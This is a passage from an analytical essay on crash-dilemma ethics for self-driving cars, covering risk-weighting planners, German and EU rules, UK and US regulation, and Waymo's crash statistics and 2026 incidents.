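The cyclist example shows how the weights affect the car's choice. Suppose death counts as a harm of 1, a collision would be equally severe from either position, and nobody is responsible for the danger. Then only the first two principles affect the choice. In Position 1, the average risk is 1.05 in a million and the two people's risks differ by 1.5 in a million. In Position 2, the average is 1.15 and the difference is 0.1. With equal weights, Position 1 scores 2.55 and Position 2 scores 1.25, so the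 car chooses Position 2, which has the lower score. It would choose Position 1 only if the designer gave average risk more than 14 times the weight of equality.

The equality principle can also recommend something absurd. If a third position gave both the cyclist and the occupant a risk of 1.9 in a million, the difference between their risks would be zero. The planner would rank this position above Position 1, even though it is more dangerous for both people. Philosophers call this problem "levelling down". A designer can avoid it by first discarding options that are worse for everyone, as on the bridge.

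#### Responsibility

The planner assigns responsibility in three ways. It calculates the area each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules, and holds anyone who causes a collision by leaving that area responsible for it. It gives drivers of motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however they behave, because heavy vehicles create more danger on the road. It also considers who had room to avoid the collision, so a driver who hits the car in front is normally responsible.

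The designers never discount a person's risk completely, and they say the formula never makes the car increase a responsible person's risk without benefit to others. But the published equations average the risks in the Bayes principle and sum the discounts. With four people nearby, discounting one person's risk by more than a quarter would therefore make that risk count as a benefit in this part of the formula. The designers presumably meant to average both. They also admit that the planner could not detect all the differences in responsibility that matter to Kauppinen.

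#### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weight, the selfish one accounted for only the car's own risk, and the standard one did not account for risk. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

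Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others to less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker, because there were few of them and pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. They chose equal weights only as an example, and think society should decide the real ones.

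### Critics and successors

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to this work in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the debate as a complaint that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. The cyclist example supports the second complaint, since the Bayes and equality principles favour different positions. That is a reason to defend the choice of weights publicly, but any planner that considers more than one principle will face such conflicts.

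Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car may have calculated that it can safely overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in, but the other driver does not know that. The researchers' own planner also estimates how well others can predict the car. In one simulation, it merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. A version that counted only other people's risk did worst overall. It greatly increased the danger to the car without consistently making others much safer than the version that balanced both risks. An engineer can therefore reject such a planner without first deciding how much an occupant's life should count.

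Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a car by trial and error instead of programming it to compare paths. The car earned rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, and had to keep a measure of risk below a set limit. The ethical version used the Bayes, equality and maximin principles from Geisslinger and colleagues, the selfish version counted only the car's own risk, and the standard version had no risk measure. They trained the cars on 1,300 scenarios recorded in American cities and tested them on another 75. The table shows average risk scores under the strictest limit.

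| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The differences between the selfish and ethical versions are small compared with how much the scores varied. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version also protected itself slightly better than the ethical one. The improvement over the standard version is much larger and benefited both the car and everyone else. Much of safe driving, such as slowing down early and keeping a distance, seems not to require trade-offs between people.

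One test scenario involved a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to overtake with very little room, while the ethical version stayed behind. But two other cars trained with the same ethical costs also made risky attempts to overtake. One had no memory of the previous few moments, and the other had no extra practice on rare, dangerous events. The ethical costs were not enough to make a car drive well without effective training.

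### Are judgments about risk better founded?

When a trade-off remains, such as the choice between the two positions for passing the cyclist, someone has to judge whose risk matters more. These judgments might be no more reliable than intuitions about trolleys, because people reason badly about small probabilities. But engineers can consider consent, benefit and vulnerability, which trolley cases usually leave out.

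Consent is a reason to favour protecting the cyclist, who did not choose to have a car pass, over the occupant, who chose to travel by car. It is a limited reason, because passengers are unlikely to know how their car positions itself, and nobody could drive anywhere if every road user had to agree.

Passing saves the occupant time but does not benefit the cyclist. Sven Ove Hansson has argued that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Whether it does depends partly on how the person travels. Someone who cycles and rides in cars equally often is better off with Position 1, under which one pass in each role carries a combined risk of 2.1 in a million, compared with 2.3 in a million under Position 2. Someone who only cycles is much better off with Position 2. Travel surveys can measure how many people are in each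 group, but facts alone could not settle what to do in Switch.

**Vulnerability.** A cyclist has no metal shell, and the formula for velocity shows how unequally a collision affects those involved. The planner's harm scores already reflect this, so a designer who also gives cyclists extra weight for fragility may count the same fact twice. The earlier judgment that car users should not shift their risks onto cyclists is a separate reason for extra weight.

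In the cyclist example, all three considerations give some reason to count the cyclist's risk for more than the occupant's. Engineers don't need to agree on exactly how much more, because harm minimisation also selects Position 2 if they multiply the cyclist's risk by any number above about 1.3. People who would choose 1.5, 2 or 5 can therefore accept the same policy. Engineers can also correct the policy if injury records show that cyclists are doing worse than expected.

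These considerations sometimes conflict. Goodall imagines cars that leave extra room behind vehicles likely to cause severe damage in a crash. Over time, this could lead to more crashes with smaller, cheaper cars, whose owners may be poorer. That may be unfair even though those owners have consented to car travel and benefit from it as much as anyone else.

In Goodall's bridge case, the three considerations provide even less guidance. Everyone in the car and on the bus chose to travel by motor vehicle and benefits from it, and none of them has agreed to die for the others. The car's occupant is more vulnerable than anyone on the bus, which is a reason not to send the car over the edge. But vulnerability does not determine how many bus passengers the car may endanger to protect its occupant.

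## What have governments required in place of a solved ethics?

Governments have had to decide whether to allow self-driving cars while philosophers still disagree about whose risk matters more. Germany has gone furthest in writing rules for crash dilemmas, and the drafters admitted where they could not agree.

### The German commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the motorists' club ADAC. They spent ten months discussing self-driving cars and trying them out, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with one of the members. The commission wrote 20 rules, three of which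 deal with unavoidable crashes.

Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. The commission knew of counterexamples, such as property damage that causes an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a whole city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

Rule 8 is about genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission says these decisions depend on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, so they cannot be clearly standardised, "nor can they be programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable."

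According to the rule, any response will remain open to ethical objection. That doesn't mean that engineers can't program a response, or that every response is wrong. The argument from human difficulty needs a stronger claim, because a strategy, like a speed limit, may be defensible even if people can question it.

The rule also compares the car with "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements", whose decision no software can replace or anticipate. The evidence about how drivers behave in emergencies gives this comparison little support.

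The legal part of rule 8 is more convincing. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, based on the situation that driver faced. A programmer would have to turn that leniency into a general permission to kill, granted in advance, but excusing someone is different from giving them permission. The commission therefore wanted an independent public agency to study crashes involving automated vehicles and learn from them.

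Rule 9 forbids cars to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, regardless of how many people would prefer to spare the young. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

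The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the sentence about reducing injuries. The commission tries to reconcile them by separating decisions about known victims from decisions made in advance. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save other people, because this would treat them as mere instruments. A programmer, by contrast, doesn't know who will be in a future crash. The commission argues that if a program reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", it was in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

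Like Gogoll and Müller's case for harm minimisation, this argument is hard to apply when people's risks differ. Suppose a program cuts the yearly risk of death from 20 to 15 in a million for people who travel by car, and from 20 to 10 in a million for cyclists. Everyone is safer, but cyclists benefit more, so the argument strictly does not cover the program. If the argument required only that everyone's risk fall, it would also cover many other programs that divide the benefit differently, and an engineer would still have to choose one.

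The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought that saving as many people as possible might be reasonable when several lives are already in danger, but its members did not reach a consensus and called for more research. The people on Goodall's bridge are already in danger, which is a reason to send the car over the edge if the bus is full. The commission's view that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others is a reason against doing so.

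### What German law requires

Germany turned some of these rules into law in 2021. In the Bundestag, its parliament, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats backed the bill in committee against the votes of other parties. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
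- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

In its 2021 bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the German government argued that no list of individual dilemmas could be complete, so a general rule was a better framework for programmers.

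The statute leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it doesn't require cars to save the greater number. Harm minimisation and maximin both seem to satisfy it, since both can put human life first and ignore age, and each reduces harm by its own measure. Two German cars could therefore take different paths on the bridge and both comply with the law.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance, sets more detailed technical requirements. A car must detect the people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all of them, and manoeuvre accordingly. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by braking, or by swerving without endangering anybody. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, it must not give the other person's protection a lower priority than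 theirs.

That last requirement seems to bar manufacturers from offering an "ethical knob" setting that values a passenger's life above a stranger's. But even if the car weighs all lives equally, an engineer still has to choose between harm minimisation and maximin.

The ordinance gives figures for braking and acceleration, but none for comparing a risk to one person with risks to several. Engineers must assume that other vehicles brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a car with standing passengers may normally accelerate at no more than 2.4 metres per second squared.

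German law also tries to keep cars out of trouble, much as Ruth Barcan Marcus recommended for moral dilemmas in general. Cars may drive only in areas that an authority has approved, and the bill mentions ungated level crossings as possibly unsuitable. A human supervisor can deactivate the car remotely or approve an unusual manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. None of this helps once a bus has veered across the road, because the supervisor would have no time to respond.

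### The European Union

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert group advising the European Commission treats a dilemma as a limiting case of managing risk, the idea that Geisslinger and colleagues adopted for their planner. The group doesn't prescribe an outcome for dilemmas because, it says, it may be hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management becomes one. It considers what the car does acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout the events leading to the crash and nobody could reasonably have prevented the dilemma.

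Under the principles, no group of road users, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should be at more risk from automated cars than from comparable conventional driving, and benefits such as cleaner air cannot make up for extra injuries. Regulators may also require cars to give more protection to groups that suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road, as long as this does not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level.

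Such a limit can sometimes settle a choice without anyone comparing the value of two people's safety. In the earlier example of passing a cyclist, moving towards the oncoming traffic protected the cyclist but raised the occupant's risk to 1.2 in a million. The car may do this if conventional driving exposes occupants to a risk of 1.5 in a million, but not if that risk is 1.0 in a million. If both of the car's possible positions are safer for everyone than conventional driving, the limits allow either, and someone still has to choose between them.

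Bonnefon and colleagues' account of dilemmas has the same problem. They write that a car's behaviour can "organically emerge" from the way it distributes risk. On the bridge, that behaviour depends on the weights in the car's cost formula, so it is only as defensible as those weights. The group's principles don't supply the weights, so it is sensible that the group wants the public to help decide what the principles imply.

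In 2022, the European Union followed with binding requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Under these, the car must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, and should take people's vulnerability into account. The table compares these requirements with the German rules.

| Question | German commission | German law | EU rules of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the car consider personal characteristics, such as age? | No | No | No |
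| May it put its occupants first? | It must not sacrifice uninvolved people, but occupants need not sacrifice themselves | It must not give others lower priority | It must not give others lower priority |
| Should it save the larger group? | No consensus | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

### Britain and the United States

Britain has adopted a general standard of driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the self-driving test if its makers intend it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The government must also publish a Statement of Safety Principles to guide decisions about which cars to authorise. The principles must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

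British courts already use this standard to judge whether people drive safely. It describes how drivers should behave, so it is more demanding than the average driver's record, which includes speeding and looking at phones.

The UK government published draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British Insurance Brokers' Association, reported that the final statement was due to go before Parliament in 2027. The draft covers vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. None of these five themes is specifically about choosing between victims. Careful drivers seldom have to make that choice, and they aren't necessarily good at it.

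In early November 2026, the United States had no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, though the first were in development (Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*). In July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had warned that driverless vehicles were repeatedly getting in the way of police and other first responders. Later that month it said it was speeding up work on the standards. States have their own laws. In Arizona, for example, if a car's driving system fails, the car must reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the law does not specify what the car should do if every option would hurt someone.

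Tsipursky wants the federal standards to cover exceptional situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through against the signal. Manufacturers would have to identify where ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, then demonstrate what the car does in each case. Regulators would not need to read all of the software.

The same kind of test could reveal how a car handles crash dilemmas. A regulator could simulate Goodall's bridge with 10, 40 and 80 people on the bus and record which path the car takes. This would work even for a car controlled by a single trained network. The regulator would learn the car's decision strategy but would need some other basis for approving it.

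### The duties of a lawful driver

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues think existing law already provides much of that basis. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to injure them. Gerdes and colleagues propose holding self-driving cars to the same duties. If another road user breaches their own duties and comes into conflict with the car, the car should try to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But it should not shift the harm onto people outside the conflict, because it still owes them a duty of care.

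Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead without looking. A motorcyclist is approaching in the next lane. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes hard, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If it swerves, it hits the motorcyclist, who is riding lawfully and is not involved in the conflict. The car should therefore brake and stay in its lane. It should do the same if five pedestrians step out, even though harm minimisation might then favour swerving.

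If the next lane were empty, the car could cross into it, even over a solid line, because this would endanger nobody. Bonnefon and colleagues similarly accept that a car may sometimes break a traffic rule for safety, though not for comfort or to save time.

This approach is easier to program than Kauppinen's principle of responsibility. A car can often detect that the motorcyclist is keeping to the correct lane. It doesn't need to determine whether the pedestrian was careless or had followed a misleading sign.

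Suppose one person runs into the lane from the left and three run in from the right, too close for the car to stop. The car can miss either the one or the three by steering slightly within its lane, but it can't miss both. All four are in the conflict because they entered the car's path, so the car has the same duty of care to each of them, and that duty gives no reason to steer either way. German law would forbid basing the choice on their ages, but the German commission could not agree on whether the number of people should matter.

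The bridge case is similar. The bus driver has left the correct lane, but everyone in both vehicles is part of the conflict. A driver's duty of care is unlikely to require driving off a bridge to protect the people in an oncoming vehicle, so the car may brake and accept the head-on crash. The approach doesn't settle whether 40 passengers on the bus would be a good enough reason to drive off the bridge instead.

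### Can a fair procedure make a rule legitimate?

None of these governments has proved that its rules are morally correct. They could instead argue that a rule made through a fair public procedure is legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept its authority.

Rawls compared two kinds of procedure that help explain this. In a fair bet, no result is right in advance, and any result is fair because the betting was fair. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. People still have reason to respect the verdict unless an appeal overturns it.

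If harm minimisation and maximin are both permissible rules for crashes, a fair public choice between them is enough, and nobody can complain that it was mistaken. If only one of them is right but nobody knows which, the public's choice, like a court's verdict, may be wrong but still deserves some respect.

The argument for relying on procedure is that cars need a rule, and if the public doesn't make one, each manufacturer will, probably in private. Neither careful thought nor expert opinion has settled what the rule should be, but a procedure that gives everyone an equal say at least treats those who lose as equals. A cyclist who is outvoted on how closely cars may pass has a reason to accept the result that they would not have if a carmaker had chosen the distance to please its customers.

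A fair procedure can make a strategy lawful and help to justify it to the people it puts at risk, but only if the strategy's content is also defensible. If a majority voted for cars to hit poor people before rich ones, the vote would not justify the rule to the poor. German law doesn't leave such matters to a simple majority, because the constitution protects human dignity. Even when the content is defensible, a fair procedure cannot show that the strategy is morally correct.

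The procedures so far have been only partly fair in this sense. A minister chose the German commission, whose members included two carmakers' executives but nobody from a cyclists' or pedestrians' association. But an elected parliament then debated and passed the law. In Britain, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation paper, invited responses from anyone with an interest in road safety and said they needed no technical expertise. The government also commissioned *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a study in which members of the public discussed what "careful and competent" should mean. Both are useful ways to find out what people think, but ministers decide what to do with the answers.

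#### Could the procedure entrench a mistake?

A mistaken rule does more damage once it is law, because every manufacturer has to follow it. For example, if a regulator required the equality principle from Geisslinger and colleagues' planner without a safeguard against levelling down, every car would have the same flaw. Companies that had designed their cars around the rule might resist changing it, and official approval could discourage people from questioning it.

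Regular review would reduce this danger. The German bill provided for an evaluation of the law after the end of 2023, and Bonnefon and colleagues recommend recording what happens in dilemmas and using the results to update cars' software. Crash records can show that a rule kills more cyclists than expected, but not whether it was right to accept the expected deaths, so the people at risk also need a way to challenge the rule itself. This objection therefore supports making rules easy to revise rather than leaving the choice to manufacturers, who can make the same mistakes where fewer people will notice.

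#### Does a human standard bring back the problem?

Britain's standard and the duty of care are both based on human drivers. If human reasoning about emergencies is as unreliable as the argument from human difficulty requires, it seems an odd standard for machines.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because both standards mainly concern ordinary driving, such as keeping a safe distance and slowing down when the view is blocked, and neither requires cars to copy what people do in a crash. People have a century of experience with these habits and can use crash records to check whether they work. They can also use the standard to criticise drivers. Himmelreich's example of cars stopping less readily for black pedestrians describes how people drive, and a careful and competent driver would not do this.

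The standard may still include some doubtful judgments. The duty of care depends on traffic law to determine who has caused a conflict, and traffic law reflects past decisions about who should give way to whom. A child who runs into the car's path after a ball counts as part of the conflict, although few people would say that the child should therefore bear more of the risk. This makes no difference when the car can brake or move into an empty lane, but it matters when the car can spare the child only by endangering an adult on the pavement. In that case, the fact that drivers already follow the rule protecting the adult is not enough to justify it.

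Courts excuse drivers in an emergency without deciding which way they should have steered, so the human standard doesn't settle the hardest cases. A regulator who wants cars to treat the four people in the road in a particular way will have to write a separate rule, as Germany did when it prohibited cars from putting their occupants first.

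## Is driving more safely than people enough?

The comparative argument supports self-driving cars even if every step of the argument from human difficulty is correct. Human drivers have no sound strategy for crash dilemmas either, yet every country lets them drive. If self-driving cars kill and injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, more people would die if we kept the cars off the road until philosophers agreed, and crash dilemmas would be left to people who act by reflex.

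The argument that safer driving is enough gets much of its strength from how rare dilemmas seem to be. Suppose drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, one of them in a crash dilemma, and self-driving cars would reduce the other 99 deaths to 20. Even if the cars handled dilemmas so badly that five people a year died in them instead of one, 75 fewer people would die. But the argument needs evidence that the cars are much safer, and a reason to think that a better average is enough.

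### How much safer are the cars?

The strongest independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Self-driving car companies had to report even scratched bumpers to NHTSA, but people often don't report minor crashes at all. To make the crash records comparable, the researchers read reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They kept 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

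Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles by then, so their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. An analysis that Waymo (2026) published in June found a 94 percent reduction over 220 million miles to the end of March.

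The two comparisons use different groups of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues included everyone driving in an urban area, so their San Francisco group includes drivers in Oakland, where Waymo did not generally operate. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers, because an estimate for NHTSA suggests that police never hear about 32 percent of these crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

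Both comparisons leave out freeways, and their cities get hardly any snow. Both include drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the human average, so a car could beat that average and still fall short of British law's standard of a careful and competent driver. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo has compared its software with a sober, attentive driver, but only in studies of particular conflicts. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

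Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. Robotaxis might also add traffic, but if their crash rate is 80 percent lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before the number of crashes rose.

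None of this is evidence about other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other operators publish few mileage figures or none. Axios Dallas (2026) reported in August that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

#### Do the figures settle deaths?

Crash data are still too limited to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers in the same areas had only about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

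At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about six fatal crashes. Westword, a Denver newspaper, counts three involving Waymos, and nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of them. One of the three happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period and outside the cities that the mileage covers. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance, and about a 15 percent chance of three or fewer. The figures suggest fewer deaths than with human drivers but do not establish it. Waymo itself does not report deaths separately because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough.

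Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but replaying crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds of crash that machines might cause.

### Collisions and failures in 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators, she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked from 17 mph (27 km/h). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the Waymo's speed at impact below 6 mph. The girl had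 minor injuries.

The car's speed was a choice, though the investigators describe no choice between victims. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped completely in the same distance from about 16 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet earlier. If the car had kept to 15 mph for another two seconds, it might not have touched her.

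The Dallas crash involved no such choice either. An SUV hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo had detected him stepping into the road and had slowed from 24 mph to about 5 by the time he struck its side. He died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

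These cases seem fairly typical. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* described an earlier set of 45 crashes, in which the one most clearly attributable to Waymo happened because a wheel came off. But crash reports are a poor way to count dilemmas, because they record what a car did and seldom include which other paths it could have taken or whom it would have hit there.

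Some failures never appear in crash statistics, such as when self-driving cars get in the way of first responders. NHTSA's July 2026 warning, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus on the problem immediately and called them to meetings that month.

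In March, a Waymo blocked an emergency crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said this did not significantly affect patients' care. If a patient had died because of the delay, the death would not have counted as a Waymo crash, since the car touched nobody.

### Do developers say their cars choose whom to hit?

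In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told a magazine that if a car could definitely save one person, it should "save the one in the car." After an outcry, the company said that neither programmers nor cars had any right to weigh lives against each other.

Developers since then have mostly denied that the question arises. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never reach a point where it can't prevent a crash. The French magazine was sceptical, and the Santa Monica collision supports that scepticism. The car was obeying the speed limit and braked hard, but it still hit a child. If a cyclist had been in the only other free space, the car would have had to choose between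 hitting the child and hitting the cyclist.

Chris Gerdes, who bases a car's behaviour on a driver's duties of care, accepts that conflicts happen but argues that the car should not compare victims. He says in Stanford HAI's article that "we're not allowed to choose actions that violate the duty of care".

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, has a similar rule. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists its five principles: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way aggressively, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another. According to Mobileye's Shai Shalev-Shwartz, there were no accidents in the company's simulations when every driver followed these rules.

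In Goodall's bridge example, the bus driver has already broken them. The car can avoid the bus only by causing another crash, so the last principle doesn't require it to leave the bridge. But the principle doesn't forbid this either, and like the duty of care, it gives no guidance on how to choose between two people already in the car's path. A car that follows any of these policies may never compare one person's life with another's, but its makers have still decided who bears the risk, as they would with a rule of always braking.

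Waymo has been more open about the deaths its cars will sometimes cause. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to planning for such a death and argues for a world in which no car kills anyone, whether a person or a computer is driving. Lower speeds and safer streets would help achieve that, but a city can have those and safer drivers too.

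### Is a better average enough?

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues in *The New York Times* against waiting to release self-driving cars. His essay, quoted in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

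The comparison with a medical trial is imperfect. Patients in a trial consent to take part, while pedestrians in Phoenix never agreed to share the road with robotaxis, though they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. A trial also assigns patients to treatments at random, whereas Waymo chooses where its cars drive. But the difference in safety is so large that the choice of streets is unlikely to explain all of it.

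#### The victims may be different people

Self-driving cars could hurt fewer people overall but more people in some groups. If they killed half as many people in total but twice as many cyclists, cyclists would have good reason to object. Waymo's data let us partly check for this. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes involving any injury with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, based on Waymo's benchmark.

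| Type of crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's mix of injuries differs from that of human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the total for human drivers and nearly half for Waymo. But rear-end crashes are still less frequent with Waymo, as are crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of these road users is worse off, which is roughly what the European expert group on automated vehicles demanded. The figures don't cover other groups that might be worse off, such as wheelchair users or patients waiting for an ambulance.

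Even if every group is safer, a self-driving car will sometimes kill a person whom a human driver would not have hit. That person's family can truthfully say that the person would have survived without the technology. If a city delays allowing the cars, some families could say the same about the delay, although nobody could tell them which deaths the cars would have prevented. It would be unfair to give their loss less weight just because they can't prove that the delay caused it.

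#### A fleet repeats its mistakes

A software fault that makes a fleet's cars pass stopped school buses can endanger children all over a city, while a single driver who does so endangers the children at one stop. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymos, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles and said it had updated them all by mid-November 2025. Most of the violations NHTSA knows about happened after that. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked.

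Shared software normally makes mistakes easier to fix, since one update can correct every car overnight, while each new generation of human drivers has to learn the same lessons again. But the school bus case shows that an update may not work, and an update can also introduce a fault. Waymo's crash figures combine all versions of its software because splitting the miles among them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. A good record over 271 million miles is therefore weaker evidence about a version installed last week.

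Averages also don't distinguish steady harm from a rare disaster. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that kills 1,000 people before anyone can stop the cars. The expected toll is ten deaths, the same as for a fault certain to kill ten people. A regulator could reasonably fear the disaster more, because a city's hospitals could not cope with it. To reduce that risk, the regulator could require companies to release updates to a few cars at a time.

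Such precautions cause little delay. Waymo could keep its cars away from school bus routes for a few hours a day and still drive everywhere else. If it took the whole fleet off the road until it fixed the fault, most of its passengers would go back to human drivers, who on the evidence so far injure several times as many people per mile.

#### A planned harm is harder to justify

A company that writes a rule under which certain people will die can't claim, as a driver could, that it had no time to think. It also earns money from the result. These seem like good reasons to demand more of the company than of the driver.

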